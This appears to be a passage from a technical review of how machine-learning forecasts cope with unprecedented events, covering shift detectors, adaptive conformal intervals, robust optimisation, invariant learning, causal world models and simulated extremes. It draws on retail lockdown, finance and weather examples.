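Researchers often tune a detector on some images from an unfamiliar collection and test it on others from the same collection. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares this with a stricter test on a collection that was not used for tuning. The table shows average AUROC for detectors on two standard image datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new collection | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new collection |
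|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning on unfamiliar images | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Linear rule on 13 summary measures | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Linear rule on all features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

The rule that used all the features had mostly learned to recognise the collections it was tuned on. On CIFAR-100, it performed by far the best in the usual test but worse than no tuning in the strict one. An unprecedented event is like the strict test because nobody has examples of it to tune on.

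Detectors can also seem better than they are when data arrive over time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that learn to act by trial and error. The best had an average AUROC of 0.874, while a density detector scored 0.730 and ensemble disagreement 0.720. Another detector had seemed good only because its scores differed between early and late moments in a run. Its AUROC was 0.539 when the benchmark compared normal and abnormal runs at the same moments.

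### Alarms without errors, and errors without alarms

Even a perfect detector of new inputs would not reliably predict forecast errors. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two time-series foundation models on road traffic under nine changes of conditions, such as the switch from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the models' errors stayed about the same or fell. In one dataset, errors rose by up to 29% on weekends, although the switch to weekends was the smallest shift in that dataset by the usual measures.

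The models rescale each series before forecasting, which explains much of the mismatch. If traffic on a road falls by 100 vehicles an hour and stays at the lower level, a comparison of the raw data shows a shift of 100. But the forecast also falls by 100, so its error doesn't change.

The more dangerous case is the reverse, an error with no alarm, as on the shop's first lockdown day, when demand quadrupled at an ordinary price. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts a limit on what any detector that sees only the inputs can do. If an old and a new regime are equally likely, then

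best possible accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

where δ measures how much the distribution of inputs differs between them, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 0.2, a detector can be right at most 60% of the time. In pure concept shift, with no change in the inputs, δ is 0 and the limit is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This holds for confidence, distance, disagreement or any combination of them.

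Sanderink acknowledges that the basic impossibility was already known, but the paper adds a demonstration. Averaging the error estimates for 10,000 images identified corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When the images stayed the same and only their correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. For a model that ranked up to 100 US shares, similar averages identified bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

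To be guaranteed any chance of noticing pure concept shift, a system must therefore use outcomes, which take time to arrive. Sanderink's model forecast returns over 20 trading days, so a monitor that waited for complete results was at least 20 trading days behind. Scoring the forecasts before their 20 days were up raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than using a slow-moving average of complete results.

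### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction uses the errors of past forecasts to set the width of a prediction interval. Suppose the shop has 99 past forecasts that it did not use for training. It sorts the sizes of their errors from smallest to largest. If it wants intervals that contain demand 90% of the time, it uses the 90th error as the margin on each side of a new forecast. If that error is 12 units, a forecast of 50 becomes an interval from 38 to 62.

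The method works with any forecasting model, even a bad one, because a bad model simply gets wide intervals. The argument relies on ranks. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old errors and itself, it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places and therefore inside the interval. (The share of outcomes that fall inside is called coverage.)

The new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases was equally probable. Ordinary days drawn at random from one distribution meet this condition, but the first lockdown day doesn't, because its error of 150 was always going to rank last. Aich, Aich and Jain (2025) point out in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* that using only recent errors doesn't restore the guarantee either. Even with exchangeable data, the 90%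 coverage is an average over all days, so intervals can be too wide on quiet days and too narrow on busy ones.

### Adjusting after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the target after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the share of misses the user will accept, α(t) is the method's target share at time t, and err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast the method adjusts. A miss lowers α(t), which makes the next interval wider. A success makes it slightly narrower.

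With a 10% target and a γ of 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. Suppose the lockdown keeps demand at 200, the model keeps forecasting 50, and the shop keeps using its 99 old errors, the largest of which is 30.

| Lockdown day | α(t) | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 50 ± 12 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 50 ± 15 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 50 ± 30 | Miss |
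| 4 | −0.035 | Unlimited | Success |
| 5–10 | −0.030 to −0.005 | Unlimited | Success |
| 11 | 0.000 | 50 ± 30 | Miss |

When the target share of misses falls below zero, no interval based on past errors can meet it, so the method makes the interval unlimited. An unlimited interval is certain to contain demand but doesn't help anyone decide how much to order. After day 11 the pattern repeats, with nine unlimited intervals followed by one miss. Coverage settles at exactly the promised 90%, even though none of the intervals is useful. Adding the new errors to the record would help, because the interval on day 3 would then widen to include the error of 150 from the days before and just reach 200, though the first two days would still be misses.

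Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data. With these settings, the share over T days differs from 10% by at most 19/T, so it could be as high as 29% over 100 days and 11.9% over 1,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the data stream. It gives no assurance about the first days of a shock, when the shop most needs to know how much to order.

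### Tests through real shocks

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of individual shares. Intervals with a fixed target failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90% coverage. However, they measured coverage over windows of about two years, so a bad month can go unnoticed. They also used a γ of 0.005, so α(t) would fall below zero only after 23 misses in a row.

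Aich and colleagues studied a much shorter window of 55 observations from February to April 2020, with a target of 95%. They compared two conformal methods with GARCH, a standard model in which volatility depends on its recent values.

| Method | Coverage, S&P 500 | Coverage, gold |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, recent errors, fixed target | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Adaptive conformal, γ = 0.05 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
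| GARCH | 94.5% | 70.9% |

The adaptive method did better than the fixed one in both markets, but it still missed five times in each, when fewer than three misses were expected. GARCH was best on shares and worst on gold, so results from one market were not enough to identify the best method. The sample is also small, covering 55 days of a single crisis in each market.

Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, applied adaptive intervals to 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 shares from 2012 to 2025. Overall coverage was 90.0%, which matched the target. But coverage was only 76% for the funds and 78% for the shares on the 156 days when the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, had closed at 30 or above the day before. Those days were under 5% of the total, so they barely affected the average.

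This happened partly because the method kept only the latest 250 errors, and a long calm period had pushed out those from the last period of stress. When Han and Lin reserved space for errors from earlier stress, coverage on the high-VIX days rose to 85% and 86%, with intervals about 30% wider. The gain was largest just after stress returned. The change is easy and sensible, but it relies on having errors from a similar period in the past.

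Results were worse for supply chains. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks on business records, such as predicting an order's payment terms. For these tasks, the method lists several possible answers instead of giving an interval. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, used data from February to July to set the size of the lists, and tested the models on later orders. Coverage for payment terms fell from 91% to 14%, while coverage for the sales office handling the order stayed at 99.9%. Three standard shift detectors detected a shift on all eight tasks, so they did not help identify which models would fail.

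A model's reliance on a single input was a better warning sign. The models that failed worst depended heavily on one input, which in at least two cases was a document number that rarely recurred in later data. Across 16 tasks from several fields, this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. A firm can calculate a model's reliance on one input before any shock. The link was much weaker for neural networks than for the boosted trees that Lee mainly studied.

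Adaptive conformal prediction restored much of the lost coverage, but its lists of possible answers were so long that they conveyed little except that the model was uncertain. To predict which of 459 sales groups would handle an order, it had to list between 74% and 89% of them, or at least 340 groups.

Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) combined conformal intervals with online aggregation, which continually adjusts the weight given to each of several forecasts. In *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, they found that this combination significantly outperformed the other approaches they tried on prices from the turbulent years 2020 and 2021. They also gave the models data on available nuclear capacity, which proved a powerful predictor.

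### When a model should hand over

Abstention means that a model declines to answer and passes the case to a person or a simpler rule. If a bad order costs a shop 1,000 and a manager's review costs 50, passing an order to the manager saves money on average when the chance of a bad order exceeds 5%, assuming the manager gets it right. However, the model or its detector estimates this chance, and both are least reliable in new conditions, although an unlimited prediction interval is a clear reason to abstain.

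Detectors regularly raise false alarms. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags the other 5%, so a retailer with 1,000 products would get about 50 false alarms on a day when nothing had changed. Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more of the inputs that really are unfamiliar.

Accurate alarms can still make a trading strategy perform worse, as happened in a simulation of Sanderink's share-ranking model. A monitor based on past results stopped all trading on 47% of days, and 80% of its alarms came on days when the rankings were poor. But the strategy's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its risk, was 1.88 with these controls and 2.73 without any, so many of the skipped days would apparently have been profitable. The largest loss in a crisis shrank only from 7.4% to 6.7%. A rule based on the VIX did no better at choosing days, and it raised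 false alarms in three profitable periods. The simulation covered one strategy on one group of AI-related shares, so the exact figures matter less than the overall result.

Abstention is also harder to manage when many models abstain at once. If hundreds of funds use similar monitors and stop trading by closing their positions, one shock could set off the kind of simultaneous selling that hit hedge funds in August 2007. The same problem can arise within a single firm. Five planners who can each review ten forecasts a day would just keep up with the retailer's 50 false alarms. If a lockdown triggered alarms for all 1,000 products, the planners would need 20 days to review them.

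## Training for worst cases and stable causes

A firm that can't count on a timely alarm can prepare its models in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over past cases, so a rare disaster has little influence on the trained model. Researchers have tried replacing the average with objectives that give more weight to bad conditions, or that favour relationships that hold when conditions change. They have also tried keeping the average but training on more varied data.

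### Planning for the worst of several distributions

Suppose a firm has to choose between two policies. Policy A loses 1 in a normal period and 20 in a crisis, and policy B loses 2 and 5. If 2% of periods are crises, the expected losses are

A: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38

B: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.06

Policy A has the lower expected loss if crises make up 2% of periods, but that share is an estimate from the past. The two policies have equal expected losses at 6.25%, and B is better above that.

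Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single estimated distribution with a set of plausible ones, called the ambiguity set. It chooses the decision whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes DRO as a blend of two older methods. Stochastic programming uses one distribution and would choose A. Robust optimisation ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, 20 for A and 5 for B, so it would choose B however rare crises were.

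With DRO, the firm's choice depends on the range of crisis shares it considers. If it believes that crises make up between 0 and 5% of periods, the worst case is 5%, where A loses 1.95 and B loses 2.15, so it still chooses A. If it extends the range to 10%, A loses 2.90 and B loses 2.30 in the worst case, so it chooses B. If the share then stays at 2%, the firm loses an average of 0.68 more per period than it would have with A, which is about half of A's expected loss.

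Both sets contain only mixtures of the calm periods and crises that the firm has already described. Neither covers a new kind of crisis in which policy B would lose 40.

Other sets contain every distribution close to the historical record, and the unprecedented events they include depend on how closeness is measured. Suppose a store has 100 weeks of records, with demand near 100 packs in all of them. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure, can only change how often the recorded levels of demand occur, so they never include a week with demand of 200. Sets based on optimal transport also let demand move to new values, up to a limit on the average distance moved. A limit of 1 pack allows one week in 100 to go from 100 to 200, because 0.01 × 100 = 1. However, someone has to choose the limit, and the record doesn't show how far demand might move in a lockdown.

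Kuhn and colleagues explain that such a set can shrink as data accumulate, until the robust decision matches the ordinary one. Shrinking the set makes sense if the concern is that a small sample misrepresents a stable world, but twenty calm years are a poor reason to shrink it if the concern is that the world will change.

Researchers who apply DRO to neural networks often divide the training data into groups and give more weight to those with the largest errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a milder version that minimises a chosen quantile of the error across environments. With 20 past environments and a quantile of 90%, training would reduce roughly the third-largest error instead of the largest. Users can read the 90% as the chance that the model will do at least that well in a new environment, but only if new environments arise in the same way as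 the old ones.

### A stock rule from 1958

The economist Herbert Scarf pioneered DRO with a problem about ordering stock, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. A shop has to order before it knows demand. It knows the mean m and standard deviation s of demand, but not the shape of the distribution. The order that gives the highest expected profit under the worst possible shape is

order = m + (s/2) × (2r − 1) / √(r(1 − r))

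Here r is the profit on each unit sold as a share of its price, so a pack that costs 0.50 and sells for 10 has an r of 0.95. If r is below s²/(m² + s²), the rule is to order nothing.

The table applies the rule to the toilet paper example, where weekly demand has a mean of 100 packs and a standard deviation of 20. The middle column shows the best number of packs to order if demand is normally distributed.

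| r | Order if demand is normal | Scarf's order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 126 | 127 |
| 95% | 133 | 141 |
| 99% | 147 | 198 |
| 99.9% | 162 | 416 |

For ordinary goods the two columns hardly differ, so the caution costs little. The gap grows when running out costs far more than having stock left over. At 99%, Scarf's order almost covers the panic week, when demand reached 200.

In the worst-case distribution behind the rule's order of 141, demand is about 95 packs in 95% of weeks and 187 in the rest. Critics argue that a rule which guards against such an unrealistic pattern may do badly in likelier ones. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order matters more than the pattern, because Scarf's orders are also the best for a smooth distribution with a heavy tail, in which very large values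 are far more common than under the normal distribution. When they mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into a standard distribution, robust orders did better than orders tailored to the standard distribution, provided r was high.

Scarf's set also allows for more frequent panics than the normal distribution does, with demand of 200 in up to 3.8% of weeks. But every distribution in the set has a mean of 100. A lockdown that holds demand at 200 for two months violates that assumption, and the rule will keep ordering too little until someone changes the mean.

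Caution doesn't always mean ordering more stock, either. The rule protects the shop's profit, which can suffer when few customers come and the shelves stay full. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (Li, Mao and Valimoradi, 2025) extends Scarf's rule to shops that dislike risk. It shows that such a shop may order more than a less cautious one when leftover stock is cheap, but orders less when stock is expensive. Some standard measures of risk always reduce the order. With one that counts only the worst half of outcomes, the paper's formula cuts the toilet paper order at an r of 95% from 141 packs to 99. A government that wants people to have supplies in an emergency would need a loss function that counts empty shelves as well as lost profit.

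### Relations that hold in every environment

DRO is designed to limit how badly a model does in its worst conditions, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find relations that don't change from one condition to another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, to look for a set of features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment.

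Suppose a lender has records from two regions. Borrowers with six months of savings repay 95% of the time in both. Airline workers repay 97% of the time in one region and 85% in the other. The best prediction for an airline worker depends on the region, so IRM should ignore the job and use the savings. In practice, training adds a penalty to the average loss. The penalty grows when a small change to the classifier would reduce the loss in one environment, which is a sign that the classifier isn't the best one there.

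*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed how easily IRM fails. The analysis assumed unlimited data from each environment, so small samples didn't cause the failures. When the features combine linearly, IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise it relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the ideal one. A bank with 30 unstable features in its lending data would therefore need at least 31 environments, but it may have records of only two or three crises.

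In the non-linear case, they proved that some predictor nearly minimises IRM's objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training data. In an environment that differs enough from those in training, it gives the same answers as a predictor trained in the ordinary way on nearly all inputs. If the unstable relations reverse, it is almost always wrong. IRM's objective therefore can't rule out such a predictor, though the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

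IRM also assumes that a relation which held in every past environment will hold in the next one. A bank that used only the relations common to past recessions would have relied on the link between unemployment and defaults, which did not hold in 2020.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Many papers in the 2010s reported that special training methods worked better on new domains, but the papers used different datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Its seven image datasets each contain several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 neural networks in total.

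No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training was right 67.0% of the time, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. With a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, ordinary training did better than all previously published results, so the older papers had apparently compared their methods with weak versions of it.

DomainBed also showed that a method's advantage can depend on which data researchers use to choose its settings. On a dataset of coloured digits designed to mislead ordinary training, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the researchers chose settings using data from the hidden domain. When they used only the training domains, as they would have to before an unprecedented event, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

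In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the average accuracy of invariant risk minimization (IRM) was within half a point of ordinary training on three of the DomainBed datasets. The paper's own causal method scored 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than existing causal methods, but other groups have yet to test this result.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. The team trained 7,402 networks and concluded that special methods offer only marginal gains. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent. The last column is for a model trained on the new domain itself.

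| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in unfamiliar recordings | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

"Marginal" is too harsh a description of the eight-point gain on the motor faults. But the third column shows whichever method scored best on each test, and a user has to choose a method beforehand. The method that did best in the kitchens did worst on the motors, where it scored below ordinary training. Even the best method on each task closed less than half of the gap to the last column.

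These tests use images, sound and video, but banks and retailers mostly have tables of numbers. The results for tables are older and no better. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), standard DRO predicted unemployment with 96.1% accuracy under shifted conditions, an ordinary neural network with 96.0%, and one variant of DRO with 92.6%. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also reports that robust and invariant methods have been ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

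### What a robust model must have learned

Despite the poor results, there is theoretical evidence that stable causes matter. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model lists the direct causes of each variable and the probability of each of its values given those causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as when a government closes a port.

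The proof works by finding the conditions under which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the firm choosing between policies A and B faces crises only when a certain port is closed. An observer knows the losses, and therefore that the best choice switches from A to B when crises reach 6.25% of periods, but doesn't know how often a closure leads to a crisis. The observer varies the share of periods in which the port is closed, tells the agent each share and records its choice. If the agent switches once the port is closed 25% of the time, a closure must cause a crisis 25% of the time, since 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. An agent that always switches at the right point must contain that probability in some form, even if nobody gave it a causal diagram.

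Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision problems, the full set of such choices reveals the causes and probabilities of every variable that affects the agent's goal. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has an error that, for small shortfalls, grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after these shifts.

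The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent has to do well after every intervention that sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others, including variables the agent can't observe, and after every random mixture of these interventions. The best decision must also depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the environment. The last condition holds for a weather forecast but not for a large fund, whose trades move prices. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this condition, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

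The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift requires at least the same knowledge. In a real crisis, though, working out what has changed may be most of the difficulty.

An agent that copes with only a few shifts may need only part of the causal model, so the theorem doesn't show that today's models contain one. The theorem doesn't provide a training method either, but it implies that no algorithm can be robust to all these shifts if the training data can't reveal what causes what. For example, records in which umbrella sales and rain always rise together don't show that banning umbrellas would leave the rain unchanged. The theorem covers changes to existing variables, so it doesn't apply to an event that introduces a new one.

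*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that giving models the correct causal diagram helped when part of the environment was hidden. When models could observe everything, those without the diagram had the same error in new conditions as those with it. This fits the theorem, which requires a robust agent to have the causal knowledge, whatever its source.

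### Varied data and its limits

If a model has to learn how the world responds to change, its training data should contain many changes. The comparisons support this. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Choi and colleagues tested 26 algorithms in more than 100,000 runs. Simple changes to the training images, of the kind that DomainBed also used, did best overall, ahead of methods designed for particular shifts. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) cites similar evidence that the robustness of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, depended largely on the choice of training data, while other factors had minimal impact.

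Training on more varied conditions can also lower a model's performance in some settings. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested driving models in conditions absent from their training. Training on two sets of conditions instead of one raised the score in one unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered the score in the original conditions from 100% to 98.3%. With three sets, the score in another unfamiliar setting fell from 99.1% to 94.1%.

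Varied training can help a model handle cases unlike any it has seen. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to work out a linear rule from a few examples. The weights in each rule define a direction. When the training rules covered only a narrow cone of directions, the models failed on rules outside it. Once the cone extended about 120 degrees from its centre, the models could handle rules in every direction, including the opposite one. They had learned a general method for working out linear rules instead of a collection of particular rules.

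A model can go beyond its examples if the new case follows the same kind of rule. All the test rules were linear, so the experiment is not evidence that a model would succeed on a nonlinear one. The weather model FourCastNet had the same limit. Its forecasts improved when its training data included strong cyclones from another tropical basin, but not when the data included intense mid-latitude storms, which work differently.

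A retailer's data in 2019 included no lockdowns, but it might have included hurricanes, strikes and snowstorms. A model trained on those events could have learned that people stock up before a disruption and that sales can multiply at an ordinary price, but not how long people would stay at home. It couldn't have learned any of this from more data on ordinary weeks.

Researchers can also optimise the choice of training data. *Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) selects the training distribution that minimises the average error over a family of possible future conditions, and reports significant gains over training on a fixed distribution. Researchers must specify this family in advance, so the method has the same weakness as an ambiguity set.

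### Losses for extreme values

The simplest way to learn more from the extremes in the data is to give them more weight. *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* (2025), a weather model, gives a weight of 2 to the highest and lowest 5% of outcomes in each training batch and 0.5 to the rest. Suppose demand for a product is 30 units 96% of the time and 40 units 4% of the time. Minimizing ordinary squared error gives a forecast of 30.4. Giving the spikes a weight of 2 and the rest 0.5 raises the forecast to 31.4, because the spikes then count as if they happened 14% of the time. This may suit a shop for which running out is worse than having stock left over, but the forecast is now too high on average. Reweighting also can't teach a model about lockdowns if the data contain none.

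Extreme-value theory goes further, because it gives a reason to extrapolate. Under mild conditions, the largest values of very different quantities follow the same family of distributions. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) gives the examples of earthquake intensities and the heights of rogue waves. For values above a high threshold, the probability that the excess is greater than x is approximately

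(1 + kx/b)^(−1/k)

where b sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail. A network can learn b and k from its inputs if its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the formula gives to each observed excess. Large values then help to determine the shape of the tail, and the model can assign a probability to values it has never seen.

That probability is very sensitive to k. Suppose demand exceeds 150 packs in 2% of weeks and b is 20. If k is 0.5, demand will exceed 250 packs about once in 12 years. As k approaches zero, the frequency falls to about once in 140 years. A short record may be consistent with both values of k.

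The shape of the tail can also change. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) found that k varied significantly over time in daily losses on the S&P 500 share index, after adjusting for current volatility. The researchers leave open what causes this variation. Updating the threshold instead of keeping it fixed substantially improved forecasts of extreme losses. The theory therefore helps most with larger versions of familiar events, and even then the process behind them must stay roughly stable.

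### Extrapolating a model's weights

*Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) describes a way to predict beyond the training data by extrapolating a model's weights. The method divides the training inputs into rings by their distance from a chosen point. A small model fits the data in each ring, and a second model learns how the small model's weights change from one ring to the next. The second model then continues the sequence to produce weights for inputs beyond those rings.

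The curve y = x² shows why this might work. Between 0 and 10, straight lines fitted to intervals of length 1 have slopes of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. Continuing the pattern to x = 20 gives a final slope of 39 and a prediction of about 400, which is correct. The decision tree from an earlier section predicted 100, and the ReLU network 300.

Nzoyem tested the method, called WeightCaster, on two small problems. On a wave with a rising trend, its squared error outside the training range was 0.35, compared with 1.32 for the best alternative and 2.37 for a standard neural network. For predicting one air-quality sensor's readings from unusually high readings of another, the errors were 0.138 for WeightCaster, 0.160 for the best alternative and 0.228 for the standard network. The basic version of WeightCaster has only six parameters.

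The paper describes the method as free of inductive biases, but it assumes that the weights will keep changing as they did within the training data. If the curve levelled off beyond x = 10, WeightCaster could not detect the change. Its error bars wouldn't reveal the problem either, since Nzoyem found that the method tends to be as confident outside the training range as inside. Both tests had a single input, and extending the method to many inputs remains future work. The method also has nothing to extrapolate when the input is within the training range but its relation to the output has changed. On the shop's first lockdown day, WeightCaster would forecast about 50 units, like any other model.

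## Adding simulated events and known laws

A model can't learn what a lockdown does to demand from training data that contain no lockdown, whatever its loss function or network design. Researchers can supply the missing information by simulating events for the model to learn from, or by building known laws into the model itself, such as the rule that a warehouse can't ship goods it doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues, who found that AI weather models did badly on the record-breaking weather of 2020, recommend both, according to KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

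### Steering a simulator towards rare events

A simulator left to run freely mostly produces ordinary weather. Researchers would have to simulate about 10,000 summers to get ten 1-in-1,000-year heatwaves, which would take far too much computing time with a detailed climate model. Rare-event sampling reduces the computing time by stopping runs that seem unlikely to produce an extreme event and copying those that seem likely to.

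Copying distorts the frequencies, so the algorithm gives each run a weight. Suppose 1,000 simulated summers have reached mid-July, and 100 of them look likely to turn very hot. The algorithm makes ten slightly different copies of each of those, and each copy counts as a tenth of a summer. It keeps 90 of the other 900 runs, and each of these counts as ten summers. If 50 of the copies and none of the other runs end in a record heatwave, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.1 / 1,000, or 0.5%. Without the weights, it would be 50 / 1,090, or 4.6%. Running all 1,000 summers without steering would have taken about as much computing and produced about five record heatwaves instead of 50.

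The main difficulty is recognising early which runs will lead to extreme heat. The usual method copies runs that are already hot, but many heatwaves begin with a change in the winds while temperatures are still normal. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI weather model to choose which runs to copy. They trained it on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple climate simulator. While PlaSim ran 400 summers in parallel, the AI model repeatedly forecast how each run would develop, and the algorithm copied those heading for extreme heat.

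With 400 runs, the method accurately estimated the strength of heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. The team could check this because PlaSim takes little enough computing power to run 50,000 times. Without steering, 400 runs gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves that occur up to about once in 50 years, and the usual steering method was accurate only up to about once in 100 years. For once-in-10,000-years heatwaves, the AI-guided method was more than 100 times as efficient as unsteered runs on most measures, though the gain in the precision of the probabilities for France was only 10 to 25 times.

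The AI model could not replace the simulator. When Lancelin and colleagues had it generate 50,000 summers by itself, it gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. It was good enough to rank the runs, while PlaSim's equations simulated the heatwaves. The experiment doesn't show how closely PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones.

A more direct method starts with the disaster researchers want to simulate and works backwards. To turn Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy, Hakim and Agrawal defined a loss that was high when the simulated storm was too weak at a chosen point off the US East Coast, or when the starting conditions differed too much from the real ones. A program calculated how each starting value affected the loss, adjusted all the values slightly to reduce the loss, and repeated this 1,000 times.

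This method finds a possible storm but doesn't estimate its probability. Emergency planners can therefore use the storm to test an evacuation plan, but insurers can't use it to set a premium. None of 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, each similar in size to the method's own changes, produced a storm close to the designed one. The designed storm also required a pocket of cold air at −22°C, about as cold as weather balloons have ever measured in the region at that time of year.

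### Training on storms that never happened

Weights also matter when a model trains on simulated events. Suppose a store adds 100 simulated panic weeks, with demand of 200 packs, to 900 ordinary weeks with demand of 100. A model trained on squared error will forecast 110 packs if it has no other information about the week. If panics really occur in 1% of weeks, the forecast should be 101, and the store can correct it by counting each simulated panic as one-eleventh of a week. The model still benefits from 100 varied examples. But the store has to estimate how often panics occur, and nobody has a reliable figure for a first lockdown.

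Sun and colleagues suggested adding simulated cyclones to the training data of models like FourCastNet, which had failed on storms stronger than any it was trained on. They preferred storms from physics-based models, because nobody had yet shown that generative AI could produce realistic extremes beyond its training data. Even physically sound storms are hard to use, since researchers must fit each one into a realistic state of the whole atmosphere.

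A later experiment with rainfall is more encouraging about generative AI. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built a model called StormGen from ten years of hourly rain over southeast Texas. It uses the first hours of a real storm and a description of the kind of storm wanted to generate many versions of the rest. For one test, the researchers removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then had StormGen continue each from its opening rainfall.

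For a typical removed storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak. From one hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen produced 64 storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of Harvey. The researchers had requested extreme storms, so this doesn't show that StormGen would have forecast Harvey. The boundary applied to combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included storms as long or as intense as some of the removed ones, though not both at once.

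The generated storms were useful for planning. In Tsao and colleagues' tests on two catchments near Houston, a catalogue of 12 historical storms covered 60% of a held-out set of flood responses. Adding generated storms raised coverage to 76%. They warn that such storms should count as scenarios, not as extra years of data, partly because StormGen produces slightly too many long, wet storms.

Simulated data can also improve forecasts of real weather, at least in ordinary conditions. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to simulate more than 10,000 years of climate, trained new models on the simulated data, and adjusted them with real data. The new models then forecast average temperatures four weeks ahead for 2018–2022. The table shows how much their probability scores improved on those of a forecast based on the previous 20 years.

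| Model | Training data | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Real only | −6.8% | 2.8% |
| Neural network | Simulated and real | −2.9% | 6.1% |
| Linear model | Real only | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Linear model | Simulated and real | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| ECMWF physics ensemble | Not applicable | −0.7% | 10.9% |
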